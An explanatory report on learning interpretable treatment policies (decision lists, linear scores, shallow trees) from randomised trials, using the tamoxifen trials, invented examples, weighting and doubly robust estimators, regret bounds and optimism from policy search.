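# Interpretable treatment policies learned from randomised trials: decision lists, linear scores and shallow trees

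## What a treatment policy is and why trials can teach one

A treatment policy is a rule that takes a patient's characteristics and returns a recommended treatment. Statisticians also call it a treatment regime or an individualised treatment rule. They learn these policies from data, preferably from randomised trials, which assign treatments at random. Some learned policies are computer models too intricate for anyone to follow. Others fit on an index card as a short list of if-then statements, a weighted sum of patient characteristics compared with a cutoff, or a tree of two or three yes-or-no questions.

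An early example comes from a breast cancer trial run by the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), an American research group. The trial compared chemotherapy with and without tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the effects of oestrogen, and the statisticians Gail and Simon analysed its data in 1985. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015) reproduce the resulting rule in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*. It uses a woman's age and her tumour's level of progesterone receptor (PR), a protein that binds the hormone progesterone. A woman aged 50 or under with a PR level of 10 femtomoles per milligram of protein or less gets chemotherapy alone, and every other woman gets chemotherapy with tamoxifen.

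The rule is a historical example, not current care. The National Cancer Institute's *Hormone Therapy for Breast Cancer* explains that doctors now choose hormone therapy by whether the tumour has hormone receptors at all. Larger studies have since contradicted both of the rule's conditions. The rule is still a useful example because it is short and the way it went wrong is instructive.

### Predicting the outcome and predicting the benefit

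Most medical formulas that turn patient characteristics into a number predict risk, such as the chance of relapse, stroke or death over some period. They use prognostic factors, which are characteristics that predict the outcome whichever treatment the patient gets. A treatment policy needs effect modifiers, which are characteristics that the treatment effect varies with. The treatment effect is the difference between outcomes under two treatments. Medical writers often call an effect modifier a "predictive" biomarker, which is confusing because prognostic factors also predict outcomes.

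An invented example shows how much they can differ. Doctors are deciding whether to add a drug to standard care for 200 patients, 100 at high risk of relapse and 100 at low risk.

| Group | Relapses per 100, standard care | Relapses per 100, drug added | Relapses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Low risk | 15 | 5 | 10 |

An aggressive tumour that lacks the drug's target could produce numbers like these. A risk score would separate the two groups very well, but giving the drug only to the high-risk group would prevent no relapses, and 55 of the 200 patients would relapse, as many as if nobody had taken it. Treating only the low-risk group would reduce the total to 45. Treating everyone would also result in 45 relapses, but would expose another 100 people to the side effects.

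Looking only at patients who took the drug would not expose the mistake. Among them, 5 in 100 low-risk and 40 in 100 high-risk patients relapse, a gap that could be wrongly attributed to the drug. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) warns that data from a single therapy generally cannot distinguish prognostic markers from predictive ones, and gives hypothetical examples of errors in both directions. In one, survival on a new therapy differs sharply by marker, but it differs just as much on the standard therapy, so the marker does not help in choosing between them. In another, patients with and without the marker do equally well on the new therapy, so the marker looks useless if only that therapy is studied. But patients with the marker do much worse on the standard therapy, so they are the ones who would gain from the new one.

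Even a true effect modifier does not always justify different treatments. If a harmless drug prevented 2 relapses per 100 in one group and 10 in the other, everyone should get it. Gail and Simon therefore distinguished interactions in which the effect varies only in size from "qualitative" interactions, in which it changes direction. They devised a statistical test for qualitative interactions, which they thought usually mattered more in the clinic. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group adds that a difference in size is enough to change the choice if toxicity or other drawbacks outweigh a small benefit in one subgroup.

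### When a risk score can serve as a policy

Because of that qualification, a risk score can still serve as a treatment policy. Suppose a drug cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion *r*. If a patient's risk without the drug is *p*, the drug lowers it by *r* × *p* in absolute terms, so patients at higher risk benefit more. If the drug's harms weigh as much as an added risk *h*, treatment is worthwhile when *r* × *p* is greater than *h*, so the policy is to treat patients whose predicted risk without the drug is greater than *h* / *r*.

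*Controlled trial of tamoxifen as a single adjuvant agent in the management of early breast cancer* (1988), by the Nolvadex Adjuvant Trial Organisation, found that tamoxifen reduced the relative risk of relapse by about 30%, with no apparent difference between prognostic subgroups. The investigators reasoned that the drug would therefore lower a woman's five-year risk of relapse by 9 percentage points if that risk was 30%, and by 3 points if it was 10%. They thought the drug virtually free of significant side effects. If its harms weighed as much as 4 points, an invented figure, the cutoff for treatment would be a risk of about 13% (4 / 0.3).

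The argument assumes that the relative effect is constant. In the invented table, the relative reduction is zero at high risk and two thirds at low risk, so treating patients above a risk cutoff selects those who do not benefit. The argument also requires that harms do not increase with risk and that the score estimates risk without the drug, which a score built on a mixture of treated and untreated patients does not do.

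Researchers distinguish two ways of using a trial. In risk modelling, they sort patients by predicted risk and check how the benefit varies with it. In effect modelling, they look directly for modifiers, the characteristics that change the benefit. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* (2025) applied risk modelling to a large stroke trial, dividing the patients into quarters by baseline risk. It gave clinicians' familiarity with risk prediction as the reason for using this method. Risk modelling is less likely to produce false findings by chance because it tests one scale rather than dozens of characteristics, but it will miss a modifier unrelated to risk.

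Tamoxifen turned out to have one modifier that matters a great deal, and it was not in the 1985 rule. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group (2011), in *Relevance of breast cancer hormone receptors and other factors to the efficacy of adjuvant tamoxifen*, pooled individual records of 21,457 women from 20 trials that compared about five years of tamoxifen with none. Among women whose tumours had oestrogen receptors (ER), the drug cut the recurrence rate by 39%. Among the rest it had no apparent effect. Once the analysts knew a woman's ER status, her PR status told them almost nothing more about her benefit:

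| Tumour | Women | Fall in 10-year recurrence, percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| ER-positive, PR-positive | 7,378 | 12.9 (1.2) |
| ER-positive, PR-poor | 2,310 | 15.0 (2.1) |
| ER-poor, PR-positive | 1,236 | 1.6 (2.9) |
| ER-poor, PR-poor | 4,748 | −1.6 (1.4) |

The age condition fared no better. ER-positive women under 45 had recurrences at 5.4% a year without tamoxifen and 3.4% a year with it.

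The NSABP trial's investigators had seen a similar pattern before Gail and Simon did, and in 1981 Fisher, Redmond and colleagues advised against the combined treatment for women aged 49 or under with receptor levels below 10. Chance may partly explain why the NSABP data suggested otherwise. Another likely reason is that the two receptors tend to occur together. About two thirds of the PR-poor women in the pooled trials were also ER-poor, so a low PR level often meant that the receptor tamoxifen needs was absent too. A policy based on PR level therefore withholds the drug from many women it could not help, but also from some who would gain 15 points.

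The risk-based argument holds fairly well within ER-positive disease. Cancer in the lymph nodes is a prognostic factor that had little influence on the *relative* effect of tamoxifen but a large influence on the absolute effect. Among women who all had chemotherapy, the Trialists' Group found that tamoxifen lowered 10-year recurrence from 24.6% to 18.0% in those with clear nodes and from 48.1% to 36.1% in those with affected nodes. The same characteristic can thus be purely prognostic on a ratio scale and an effect modifier on a difference scale. Treatment choices depend on the difference, because patients weigh it against the side effects.

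Current treatment advice is based on the tumour's receptors. *Guidance for Canadian Breast Cancer Practice* (2026) keeps five years of tamoxifen as the standard for premenopausal women with low-risk, node-negative, hormone-receptor-positive disease that lacks the growth-factor receptor HER2. Some of these women would not have received tamoxifen under the 1985 rule.

### What randomisation supplies

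Each row of the invented table compares the same patients with and without the drug, which nobody can observe for an individual. Statisticians therefore use potential outcomes. They imagine that each patient has one outcome under each treatment, fixed before anyone chooses a treatment. The 47-year-old with a PR level of 6 has one outcome if she gets chemotherapy alone and another if she also gets tamoxifen. Her treatment effect is the difference between these two outcomes, but her doctors will see only one of them.

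A patient's potential outcome under a policy is the outcome they would have if given the treatment the policy picks for them. The average of these outcomes over a population is the policy's value, which analysts can estimate from trial data without putting the policy into practice.

We cannot observe how a patient would have done on the other treatment, but randomisation lets us compare groups instead. Because treatment is assigned by chance, the women who got tamoxifen and the women who did not differ at the start only by chance, both in the whole trial and among women of any given age and receptor level. The average outcome in one arm therefore estimates what the other arm would have averaged on the same treatment. In ordinary practice doctors choose treatments for reasons, and when those reasons also affect the outcome, the comparison is confounded. For example, if frailer patients tend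 to get the milder drug, that drug looks worse than it is. Analysts of such data have to assume that they have measured every reason that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues note that this assumption holds automatically in a randomised study but cannot be tested in an observational one.

A trial's designers also know each patient's chance of getting each treatment, because they set it. That chance must be above zero for every kind of patient to whom the policy will apply, but some trials deliberately exclude some kinds of patient. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, the developers of vemurafenib, a melanoma drug, had such strong early evidence that it would not work without a particular mutation that they ran the definitive trials only in patients who had it. That was reasonable, but those trials contain no comparison of treatments for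 patients without the mutation.

Randomisation does not guarantee the other assumptions needed. Wang and Tom (2026) list one in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, that one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, which can fail for vaccines. Randomisation also does not make different kinds of patient comparable. In the tamoxifen trials, women with ER-poor tumours seemed to do about as well as treated women with ER-positive tumours, largely because so many of the ER-poor group had also had chemotherapy. The trials randomised tamoxifen but not receptor status, which is also why a stand-in like PR can be mistaken for a cause.

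Sample size is the more common obstacle. Most trials are just large enough to detect an average effect, and Wang and Tom point out that a treatment with a negligible average effect may still benefit some subgroups. Finding those subgroups takes far more patients. In a trial with equal numbers of younger and older patients, the effect estimate for each group has twice the variance of the overall estimate because it uses half the patients. The difference between the two estimates has four times the variance, or double the standard error. Detecting a difference between subgroups as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many patients, and detecting one half that size takes about sixteen times as many. Even with 9,688 ER-positive women in the pooled tamoxifen data, the difference in benefit between the PR groups was 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.4.

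Searching through many characteristics adds the opposite error, false positives. When no real difference exists, twenty independent subgroup tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (2025), a review of trial methods, reports that most trial reports still examine subgroups one at a time, despite long-standing guidance that this can cause both false positives and false negatives. Such tests also ignore that a patient belongs to many subgroups at once.

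Finally, a trial's results describe the people who joined it. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of the equivalent problem in economics, Opocher (2026) notes that the standard theory assumes the population studied is the same as the population to be treated. But clinic patients may be older or sicker than trial volunteers, or less likely to keep taking the tablets. In the tamoxifen trials, about 80% of women complied with treatment.

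### Three ways to write a policy down

The 1985 rule is a decision list, an ordered series of if-then statements in which the first condition that holds decides the treatment. It converts directly into a shallow tree. The middle row below shows an example of a linear score on the same two characteristics, with an invented cutoff.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision list | If age is 50 or under and PR is 10 or under, chemotherapy alone. Otherwise, add tamoxifen. |
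| Linear score | Add age in years to PR level. If the total is 60 or under, chemotherapy alone. Otherwise, add tamoxifen. |
| Shallow tree | Is she 50 or under? If no, add tamoxifen. If yes, is PR 10 or under? If yes, chemotherapy alone; if no, add tamoxifen. |

The list and the tree agree on every patient, but the score can differ from them because it lets one characteristic offset another. A 55-year-old with a PR level of 2 totals 57 and gets chemotherapy alone, whereas the list and the tree add tamoxifen based only on age. Zhang and colleagues prefer separate cutoffs to weighted sums, arguing that clinicians see them more often in practice. All three forms can choose among more than two treatments. For example, the same paper's list for chronic depression chooses among a drug, psychotherapy and the combination.

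In this report, a policy is interpretable if a person can carry out the whole rule, from the patient's characteristics to the recommendation, and see why it gave that recommendation. All three rules in the table meet this definition, but a model that averages a thousand trees does not, even if it is accurate and someone explains its output afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues want this property mainly because they regard a learned policy as a hypothesis, and they think clinicians should check that it makes scientific sense before anyone collects new data to test it. An oncologist who reads the 1985 rule, for example, can ask why it uses the progesterone receptor when tamoxifen acts on the oestrogen receptor.

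## Estimating from trial data how well a policy would do

The simplest way to estimate a policy's value from a randomised trial is to look at the patients who were randomly assigned the treatment the policy recommends.

### Weighting the patients who match the policy

In a hypothetical trial, investigators enrol 100 younger and 100 older patients. Within each age group, they randomly assign 50 to a drug and 50 to a control treatment, then count recoveries.

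| | Drug | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Older | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

One policy gives the drug only to younger patients. In the trial, the 50 younger patients on the drug and the 50 older patients on control got the treatment this policy recommends for them. Of these 100, 70 recovered. Randomisation alone decided whose treatment matched the policy, so the other 100 patients should do about as well under it, and its estimated value is 70%. The same method works for any other policy.

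| Policy | Patients who match it | Recoveries | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100 on the drug | 60 | 60% |
| Treat nobody | 100 on control | 55 | 55% |
| Treat only the younger | 50 younger on the drug, 50 older on control | 70 | 70% |
| Treat only the older | 50 older on the drug, 50 younger on control | 45 | 45% |

Giving the drug to everyone raises the recovery rate by only 5 points, so the trial could be mistaken for a failure, even though giving the drug to just the right half of patients raises the rate by 15 points.

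A plain average of the matching patients works here because everyone had the same chance of matching. Suppose the investigators had instead given the drug to 80 of the 100 younger patients, with the same recovery rates. The matching patients would then be 80 younger ones, of whom 64 recover, and 50 older ones, of whom 30 recover. The average would be 94 out of 130, or 72%, which is too high because younger patients are over-represented. Weighting each matching patient by one over the chance of the assignment they got corrects this. The younger patients then count as 64 / 0.8 = 80 recoveries and the older ones as 30 / 0.5 = 60. The total is 140 out of 200, or 70% again.

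In general, for a trial of *n* patients:

estimated value = (1 / *n*) × the sum, over matching patients, of (outcome / chance of the assignment received)

This works because patients with the same characteristics have the same chance, *e*, of being assigned the treatment that the policy recommends, so on average a fraction *e* of them match. Assignment does not depend on how patients would have done, so the matching patients' average outcome is what the whole group would average under the policy. Adding up only their outcomes gives *e* times the right total, and dividing by *e* corrects it. Repeating this for every kind of patient gives the policy's value. Statisticians call the method inverse probability weighting.

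The weights can make a large difference in real data. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018) reanalysed a randomised study of GAIN, a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. The chance of being assigned to the programme varied by county, from 50% to 86%. A plain comparison of the two arms suggested that the programme raised income by $208 a quarter. The estimate fell to $146 when the analysis used each county's actual assignment chances.

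If the analyst fixed a policy in advance, ordinary formulas give the uncertainty of its estimated recovery rate. The 70% in the invented trial has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. When two policies are compared, patients who would get the same treatment under both don't affect the difference. Treating only younger patients and treating everyone therefore differ only for older patients, who recovered at 60% on control and 40% on the drug. Older patients are half of the population, so this 20-point difference gives treating only younger patients an estimated advantage of 10 points overall, with a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 19.6.

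### The doubly robust score

Weighting is noisy. Someone almost certain to recover on either treatment counts as two recoveries if the randomisation happens to match the policy and as none if it does not. A doubly robust score replaces most of that noise with a prediction. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, a patient with characteristics *x* and outcome *y* has this score under treatment *a*:

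score = *m*(*x*, *a*) + (*match* / *w*) × (*y* − *m*(*x*, *a*))

The first term, *m*(*x*, *a*), is an outcome model's prediction for a patient with characteristics *x* on treatment *a*. Analysts can compute it for every patient under every treatment. The last bracket is the model's error, the actual outcome minus the prediction. *Match* is 1 if the patient got treatment *a* and 0 otherwise, so the correction applies only to patients whose outcome under *a* was observed. Dividing by *w*, the chance of getting treatment *a*, weights these corrections so that they also represent patients who got other treatments. A policy's estimated value is the average of the patients' scores, each calculated for the treatment the policy recommends for that patient.

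If the model predicts a 90% chance of recovery for the near-certain patient and the patient recovers, the score is 1.1 with a match and 0.9 without one, instead of 2 and 0. With two treatments, analysts often subtract one score from the other, as Athey and Wager do, to get a single, very noisy estimate of each patient's treatment effect.

The outcome model does not have to be right. Suppose an analyst uses one that ignores age and predicts a 60% recovery rate for anyone on the drug. Among the 100 younger patients in the invented trial:

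- the 40 who took the drug and recovered each score 0.6 + 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.4 under the drug
- the 10 who took it and did not recover each score 0.6 + 2 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.6
- the 50 on control keep the bare prediction of 0.6

The total is 56 − 6 + 30 = 80, an average of 0.8. This is the actual recovery rate among younger patients on the drug, whereas the model predicted 60%. A score of 1.4 or −0.6 cannot be one person's chance of recovery, and only averages of these scores are meaningful.

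The error cancels because *match* / *w* averages exactly 1 among patients of any given kind. The prediction therefore enters the score once with a plus sign and, on average, once with a minus sign, which leaves the weighted outcome. In an observational study, analysts also have to estimate *w*, and may get it wrong. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero, so incorrect weights don't bias the estimate. Either model can be wrong if the other is right, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

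Zhang and colleagues point out that the estimate is always consistent in a randomised trial, because the designers set *w*. Consistent means that the estimate converges on the true value as the trial grows. A good outcome model makes the estimate more precise, and a bad one can make it less precise but still leaves it consistent. This guarantee holds for a single policy chosen without looking at the outcomes.

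### Two routes to a policy

Analysts usually want to learn a policy from the data rather than evaluate one they already have. They can do this indirectly by modelling the treatment effect for each kind of patient and treating those whose estimated effect is positive. They can also choose a class of policies, estimate the policies' values directly, and select the one with the highest estimate.

The indirect route can lead to a worse policy if the model leaves out an important interaction. Suppose an analyst of the invented trial fits a regression with terms for age and the drug but not for their interaction. The regression will estimate the same 5-point benefit for everyone, so the resulting policy treats everyone and has a value of 60%. A direct search over the four policies in the table finds the one with a value of 70%. Adding the interaction would fix the regression, but in a trial with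 50 recorded characteristics the analyst does not know which interactions to add. Flexible machine-learning models can find interactions without the analyst specifying them, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the policy may then become an unintelligible black box.

The direct route is statistically easier because it requires estimating the average outcome under a policy, rather than a separate effect for every kind of patient. Choosing a treatment requires only the sign of each effect, and a mistaken sign does little harm where the effect is close to zero. Athey and Wager credit Kitagawa and Tetenov with the key result that analysts can reliably find a policy nearly as good as the best in its class without an accurate model of all the effects. The direct route also makes interpretability simple to impose, because analysts can restrict the class to policies that are easy to read, such as trees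 of depth two.

The direct route does not always produce the better policy. Hatamyar and Kreif (2023), in *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, compared both routes on simulated data, including settings that resembled their main application, infant deaths in Indonesia. Depth-two trees fitted to doubly robust scores always performed worse than black-box policies that treated wherever the estimated effect was favourable. They also always performed worse than a hybrid, the same kind of tree fitted to the estimated effects instead of the scores. The hybrid tree is a surrogate rule, because it imitates the output of a black-box model. When the true effects varied more between people, it often outperformed the black-box policy as well.

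The reason may be that a rare outcome produces a few very large scores. Suppose 2% of patients die and the trial randomises 1:1. A patient who dies on the drug has a score of about 0.02 + 2 × 0.98 = 1.98, and one who survives on it has a score of −0.02. If the drug changes the risk of death by one percentage point, a few scores near 2 will largely determine where the tree divides the patients. Modelling the effects smooths out these large scores before the search begins. The simulations imitated observational data, and the advantage may be smaller in a trial with a common outcome. Still, good large-sample theory for the direct route does not show which route is better in a trial of a few hundred patients.

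### Why the winner of a search looks too good

If a policy is fixed in advance, its estimated value is as likely to be too low as too high. But choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value is overestimated. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, stress that this happens even when the estimate for each policy is unbiased. The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The resulting gap between a policy's estimated value on the data used to choose it and its value on fresh data is called its optimism.

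More candidates mean more optimism. Suppose that all the policies in a class have the same true value and that each estimate has an independent error with a standard error of 4.5 points, as in the invented trial. The best-looking policy will then overstate its value by these amounts on average:

| Policies compared | Average optimism, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 11.3 |
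| 1,000 | 14.6 |

Actual optimism grows more slowly than this because real policies overlap, and two trees that give 90% of patients the same treatment as each other have nearly the same error. But classes of policies also get large quickly. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics and two treatments, a tree with one question can express 40 policies that treat some patients and not others. A tree of depth two has 20 choices for the first question and 19 for each of the two that follow, which makes 7,220 arrangements. Each arrangement has 16 ways to assign treatments to its four ends, which makes 115,520 trees, although many give identical recommendations.

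Optimism differs from regret, which is the gap in true value between the chosen policy and the best one in its class. If a drug does nothing for anyone, all policies have the same true value, so regret is zero whichever policy the search returns. The optimism could still be 10 points, and readers would conclude that the policy helps.

### What a regret bound promises

Theorists have worked out how fast regret shrinks as trials grow. Athey and Wager prove that if analysts choose the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate, then in large samples

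expected regret ≤ *C* × √(*S* × *d* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of patients, *d* measures the complexity of the policy class, *S* measures how variable the scores are and *C* is a constant. (The full bound has another factor, which is usually 1.) Kitagawa and Tetenov had already proved a bound that shrinks at the same rate for weighting estimates when the assignment chances are known, as in a trial. Athey and Wager extended the rate to observational data and replaced a factor based on the largest possible outcome with one based on the variance.

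The complexity *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of patients that the policies in the class can divide between two treatments in every possible way. Suppose the class contains every policy that sets a single age cutoff and gives the drug either to the patients above it or to those below it. For any two patients of different ages, these policies can treat both, neither, only the younger or only the older. With three patients, they cannot treat the middle one alone, so *d* is 2. For linear scores, *d* is the number of characteristics plus one. For trees, Athey and Wager show that complexity roughly doubles with each extra level but grows only logarithmically with the number of available characteristics.

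Quadrupling the number of patients in a trial therefore halves the bound. Adding a level to a tree raises the bound by about 40%, so the trial needs about twice as many patients to compensate. This is a statistical reason to prefer short rules, apart from their readability. Athey and Wager also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, which arises when effects are about as large as the noise in the estimates. The right choice is obvious when effects are much larger than that, and a wrong choice does little harm when they are much smaller.

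A clinician cannot use the theorem to work out how much regret to expect from a rule learned in a particular trial. Nobody has given a value for *C*, and the bound applies only above an unspecified sample size. The bound compares the chosen policy with the best in its class, so a poor tree of depth two can have no regret if every tree of that depth is poor. It also assumes that the search finds the policy with the highest estimate, but many search algorithms take shortcuts that do not ensure this. Finally, the bound is on an average over all the samples that the investigators might have drawn. Opocher emphasises that this kind of guarantee applies to the method of producing a recommendation, not to the recommendation that policymakers get from their own sample.

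In a simulation by Athey and Wager, the treatment helped or harmed people depending on the signs of two characteristics, a pattern that a tree of depth two can represent perfectly. The learned trees began to split consistently in the right places only when the sample reached somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 people. Some of the simulated people did not take the treatment they were offered, which adds noise, so a trial without this problem might need fewer people.

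### Splitting the data

The simplest way to avoid an over-optimistic estimate is to learn the policy from some of the patients and estimate its value from the others. The policy is fixed before analysts look at the second group's outcomes, so the ordinary estimates and confidence intervals are valid. However, both steps have fewer patients. If the investigators of a 600-patient trial keep 200 for testing, the estimated value may have a standard error of 4 or 5 points, as in the invented trial.

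An estimate from a single split also depends on how the patients happen to be divided. For the breast cancer trial behind the 1985 tamoxifen rule, Zhang and colleagues split the patients at random 100 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and testing it on the other 20%, and averaged the results. In cross-validation, a more systematic version, analysts divide the patients into, say, ten equal groups, learn a policy from nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been tested once.

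The ten policies may differ from one another, and none of them is the published policy, which analysts learn from all the patients. Cross-validation therefore evaluates the learning procedure, not the published rule. In the GAIN data, six of the ten one-question trees offered the programme to people who had finished high school and the other four offered it to people with children, so the cross-validated estimate is an average over both rules. Athey and Wager recommend cross-validation for choosing the depth of a tree, but suggest a single split of the data, or a more sophisticated variant, for estimating the accuracy of one particular rule.

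Cross-fitting applies the same idea to the outcome model inside a doubly robust score. Analysts compute each patient's score with a model fitted to other patients, so that nobody's outcome influences their own prediction. The estimate of a policy's value is still too favourable if analysts average the same scores they used to choose the policy, because they searched for a policy that did well on those scores. To avoid this, they must also learn the policy without the test patients. Some medical papers use "cross-fitted" for an estimate that meets both conditions.

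Confidence intervals for cross-validated estimates should also account for the uncertainty from the random splits. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) derives variance formulas that include it. The formulas rely only on random sampling of patients and random assignment of treatment, so they apply to any learning method. Bastani and colleagues list several newer methods that correct for optimism without holding out any patients' data.

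Bastani and colleagues note that learned policies often fail to show a statistically significant improvement on held-out data, and they propose choosing the policy with that test in mind. In their analysis, the policy most likely to pass makes small, high-confidence changes to the original study's assignment probabilities. For many patients, it therefore recommends a probability instead of a treatment. That may suit an online service, but it is hard to write on an index card, and a clinician who wants a definite recommendation has to accept a noisier test.

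### Choosing what to compare a policy with

A policy's value means little without a comparison, so Imai and Li compare it with the value of a random rule that treats the same share of patients. In the invented trial, treating only the younger patients means treating half of all patients. Treating a random half would give (60% + 55%) / 2 = 57.5%, so choosing by age adds 12.5 percentage points.

A policy can have a higher value than another and still choose patients badly. Suppose 50% of patients recover without a drug and 70% with it. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 40 percentage points for a fifth of patients and by 15 for the rest.

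| Policy | Share treated | Recovery rate | Random rule with the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those who gain most | 20% | 58% | 54% |
| Treat everyone else | 80% | 62% | 66% |

The second policy has the higher value only because it treats four times as many people. It withholds the drug from those who need it most, and treating the same number of patients at random would do better. The comparison with a random rule is most useful when a treatment is scarce or expensive. If this drug were free and harmless, the best policy would be to treat everyone, which has a value of 70% and requires no knowledge of the patients.

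Clinicians who can prescribe either treatment should therefore compare a policy with giving everyone the single best treatment. In the invented trial, that treatment is the drug, at 60%, so the policy's advantage is 10 percentage points, not 12.5.

### A measured case: drugs for septic shock

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure during a severe infection. Doctors start with norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, and sometimes add vasopressin or epinephrine. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, studied these choices in the hospital records of 2,415 American patients. Treatment was not randomised, so the analysts had to estimate each patient's chance of receiving each treatment from 24 patient characteristics.

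The analysts fitted a tree of depth two to doubly robust scores. The tree first splits patients by whether their highest dose of these drugs in the previous six hours was above a cutoff. Among patients at or below the cutoff, those aged 60 or under stay on norepinephrine alone and older patients also get epinephrine. Among patients above it, those with very low blood pressure get vasopressin and the others get epinephrine. They then estimated how many patients would die in hospital within 14 days under each strategy.

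| Strategy | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 47.31% |
| Norepinephrine alone for everyone | 46.67% |
| Vasopressin added for everyone | 48.28% |
| Epinephrine added for everyone | 37.01% |
| Tree, on the data that chose it | 27.87% |
| Tree, cross-fitted | 37.89% |

On the data used to fit it, the tree appeared to save about 9 more patients per 100 than the best fixed strategy. In the cross-fitted estimate, it did slightly worse than that strategy. The first estimate was too optimistic by 10.02 points, even though the tree had only three questions and the dataset was larger than many trials. Cross-fitting also removed half of the tree's apparent improvement over the doctors' choices, and giving everyone epinephrine would achieve all of the remaining half.

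The confidence interval for the tree's in-sample mortality ran from 18.73% to 32.34% and did not include the cross-fitted estimate. Such an interval allows for chance differences between patients but does not correct for the search for the best tree. Zhang, Han and colleagues gave no interval for the cross-fitted estimate. They explained that resampling the patients while holding the tree fixed would make the interval too narrow, and that refitting the tree to each resample does not yield a valid standard error. When they refitted the tree to 2,000 resamples, the most common first question appeared in only about 20% of them.

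The study does not establish that everyone should get epinephrine either. The interval for that strategy runs from 29.43% to 47.59%, and sicker patients may have received different drugs for reasons not in the records. In a second database of 568 patients, adding epinephrine led to an estimated 0.73 more deaths per 100, compared with 9.66 fewer in the first, and the interval extended more than 25 points on either side. The analysts present the tree as a summary of their estimates, not as a rule for treating patients.

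### Why trials are weak for interactions

Optimism would be a smaller problem if trials measured differences between subgroups precisely. The statistical power of a trial is its chance of producing a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. The plan for a hormone treatment trial in infertile men, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, includes a typical calculation. The trial needs 388 men in each arm, before allowing for dropouts, to have 80% power to detect an increase in the success rate from 40% to 50%.

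With 776 men, the estimate of the average effect has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a true effect of 10 points is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives 80% power. The estimated difference in effect between two equal-sized groups of men has twice the standard error, about 7.1 points, and the power to detect a difference depends on how large it is.

| True effects in the two groups, points | Difference | Power with 776 patients | Patients needed for 80% power |
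|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 and 12.5 | 5 | 10% | about 12,400 |
| 5 and 15 | 10 | 29% | about 3,100 |
| 0 and 20 | 20 | 80% | 776 |

In the trial's plan, the investigators expect sufficient power to detect differences of 10 points or more between the two groups of men. By this calculation the power at 10 points is only about 30%, even with all 860 men they intend to recruit. Unequal groups lower the power, to about 20% if one group has 20% of the 776 men. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* gives the rule of thumb that a trial is generally large enough to detect an interaction twice the size of the overall effect, which agrees with the last row of the table. It also warns that a non-significant interaction test may give the false impression that a treatment works equally well for everyone.

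Low power also distorts positive findings. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that, in the case in the first row, only about 10% of trials find a significant difference, and those that do overestimate it more than threefold on average. A true difference of 5 points would appear as about 17. This is another instance of the winner's curse, caused here by selecting for significance rather than by a search.

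A trial of clomethiazole, a sedative, for stroke had a suspicious subgroup result. According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, the drug appeared to help the 545 patients with one severe type of stroke, with an odds ratio of 0.62, and leaned towards harm in the other 808, with an odds ratio of 1.15. Anyone could turn that into a one-question policy, but the article doubts that a follow-on trial was justified without an explanation for both the benefit and the harm. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* describes its own trial as clearly underpowered for interactions and uses the estimated differences only as hypotheses for larger trials.

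Low power matters less when a drug has no drawbacks, because then only a group it harms should go without it. With two equal groups, the drug can harm one only if its effects on them differ by more than twice the average effect. If the investigators named the groups in advance, a trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has at least 80% power to detect a difference that large.

When a drug has drawbacks, as most do, smaller differences matter too. Suppose the side effects weigh as much as 8 points of benefit and the true effects are 5 and 15 points, as in the second row. The best policy now treats only the second group. Compared with treating everyone, it spares half of the patients a net loss of 3 points, which improves the average by 1.5 points. With 776 patients, the trial's estimate of that improvement would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and detecting the improvement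 with 80% power would take about 17,000 patients.

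## Decision lists

A decision list pairs each of several conditions with a treatment and ends with a default treatment for anyone who meets none of the conditions. Zhang and colleagues took decision lists from computer science, where researchers had used them to write readable classifiers. They learned the list below from a trial that compared the antidepressant nefazodone, psychotherapy and the combination of the two in people with chronic depression.

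| Order | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somatic anxiety score above 1 and retardation score above 2 | Nefazodone |
| 2 | Hamilton anxiety score above 23 and sleep disturbance score above 2 | Psychotherapy |
| Default | Everyone else | Combination |

Somatic anxiety means the physical symptoms of anxiety, and retardation here means slowed thought, speech and movement. The scores come from the Hamilton rating scales for anxiety and depression.

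In symbols, a list of length *L* is {(*c*₁, *a*₁), …, (*c*_L, *a*_L), *a*₀}. Each *c* is a condition that is true or false for any patient, each *a* is a treatment, and *a*₀ is the default. The depression list has length 2. A list of length 0 has only a default, so it gives everyone the same treatment.

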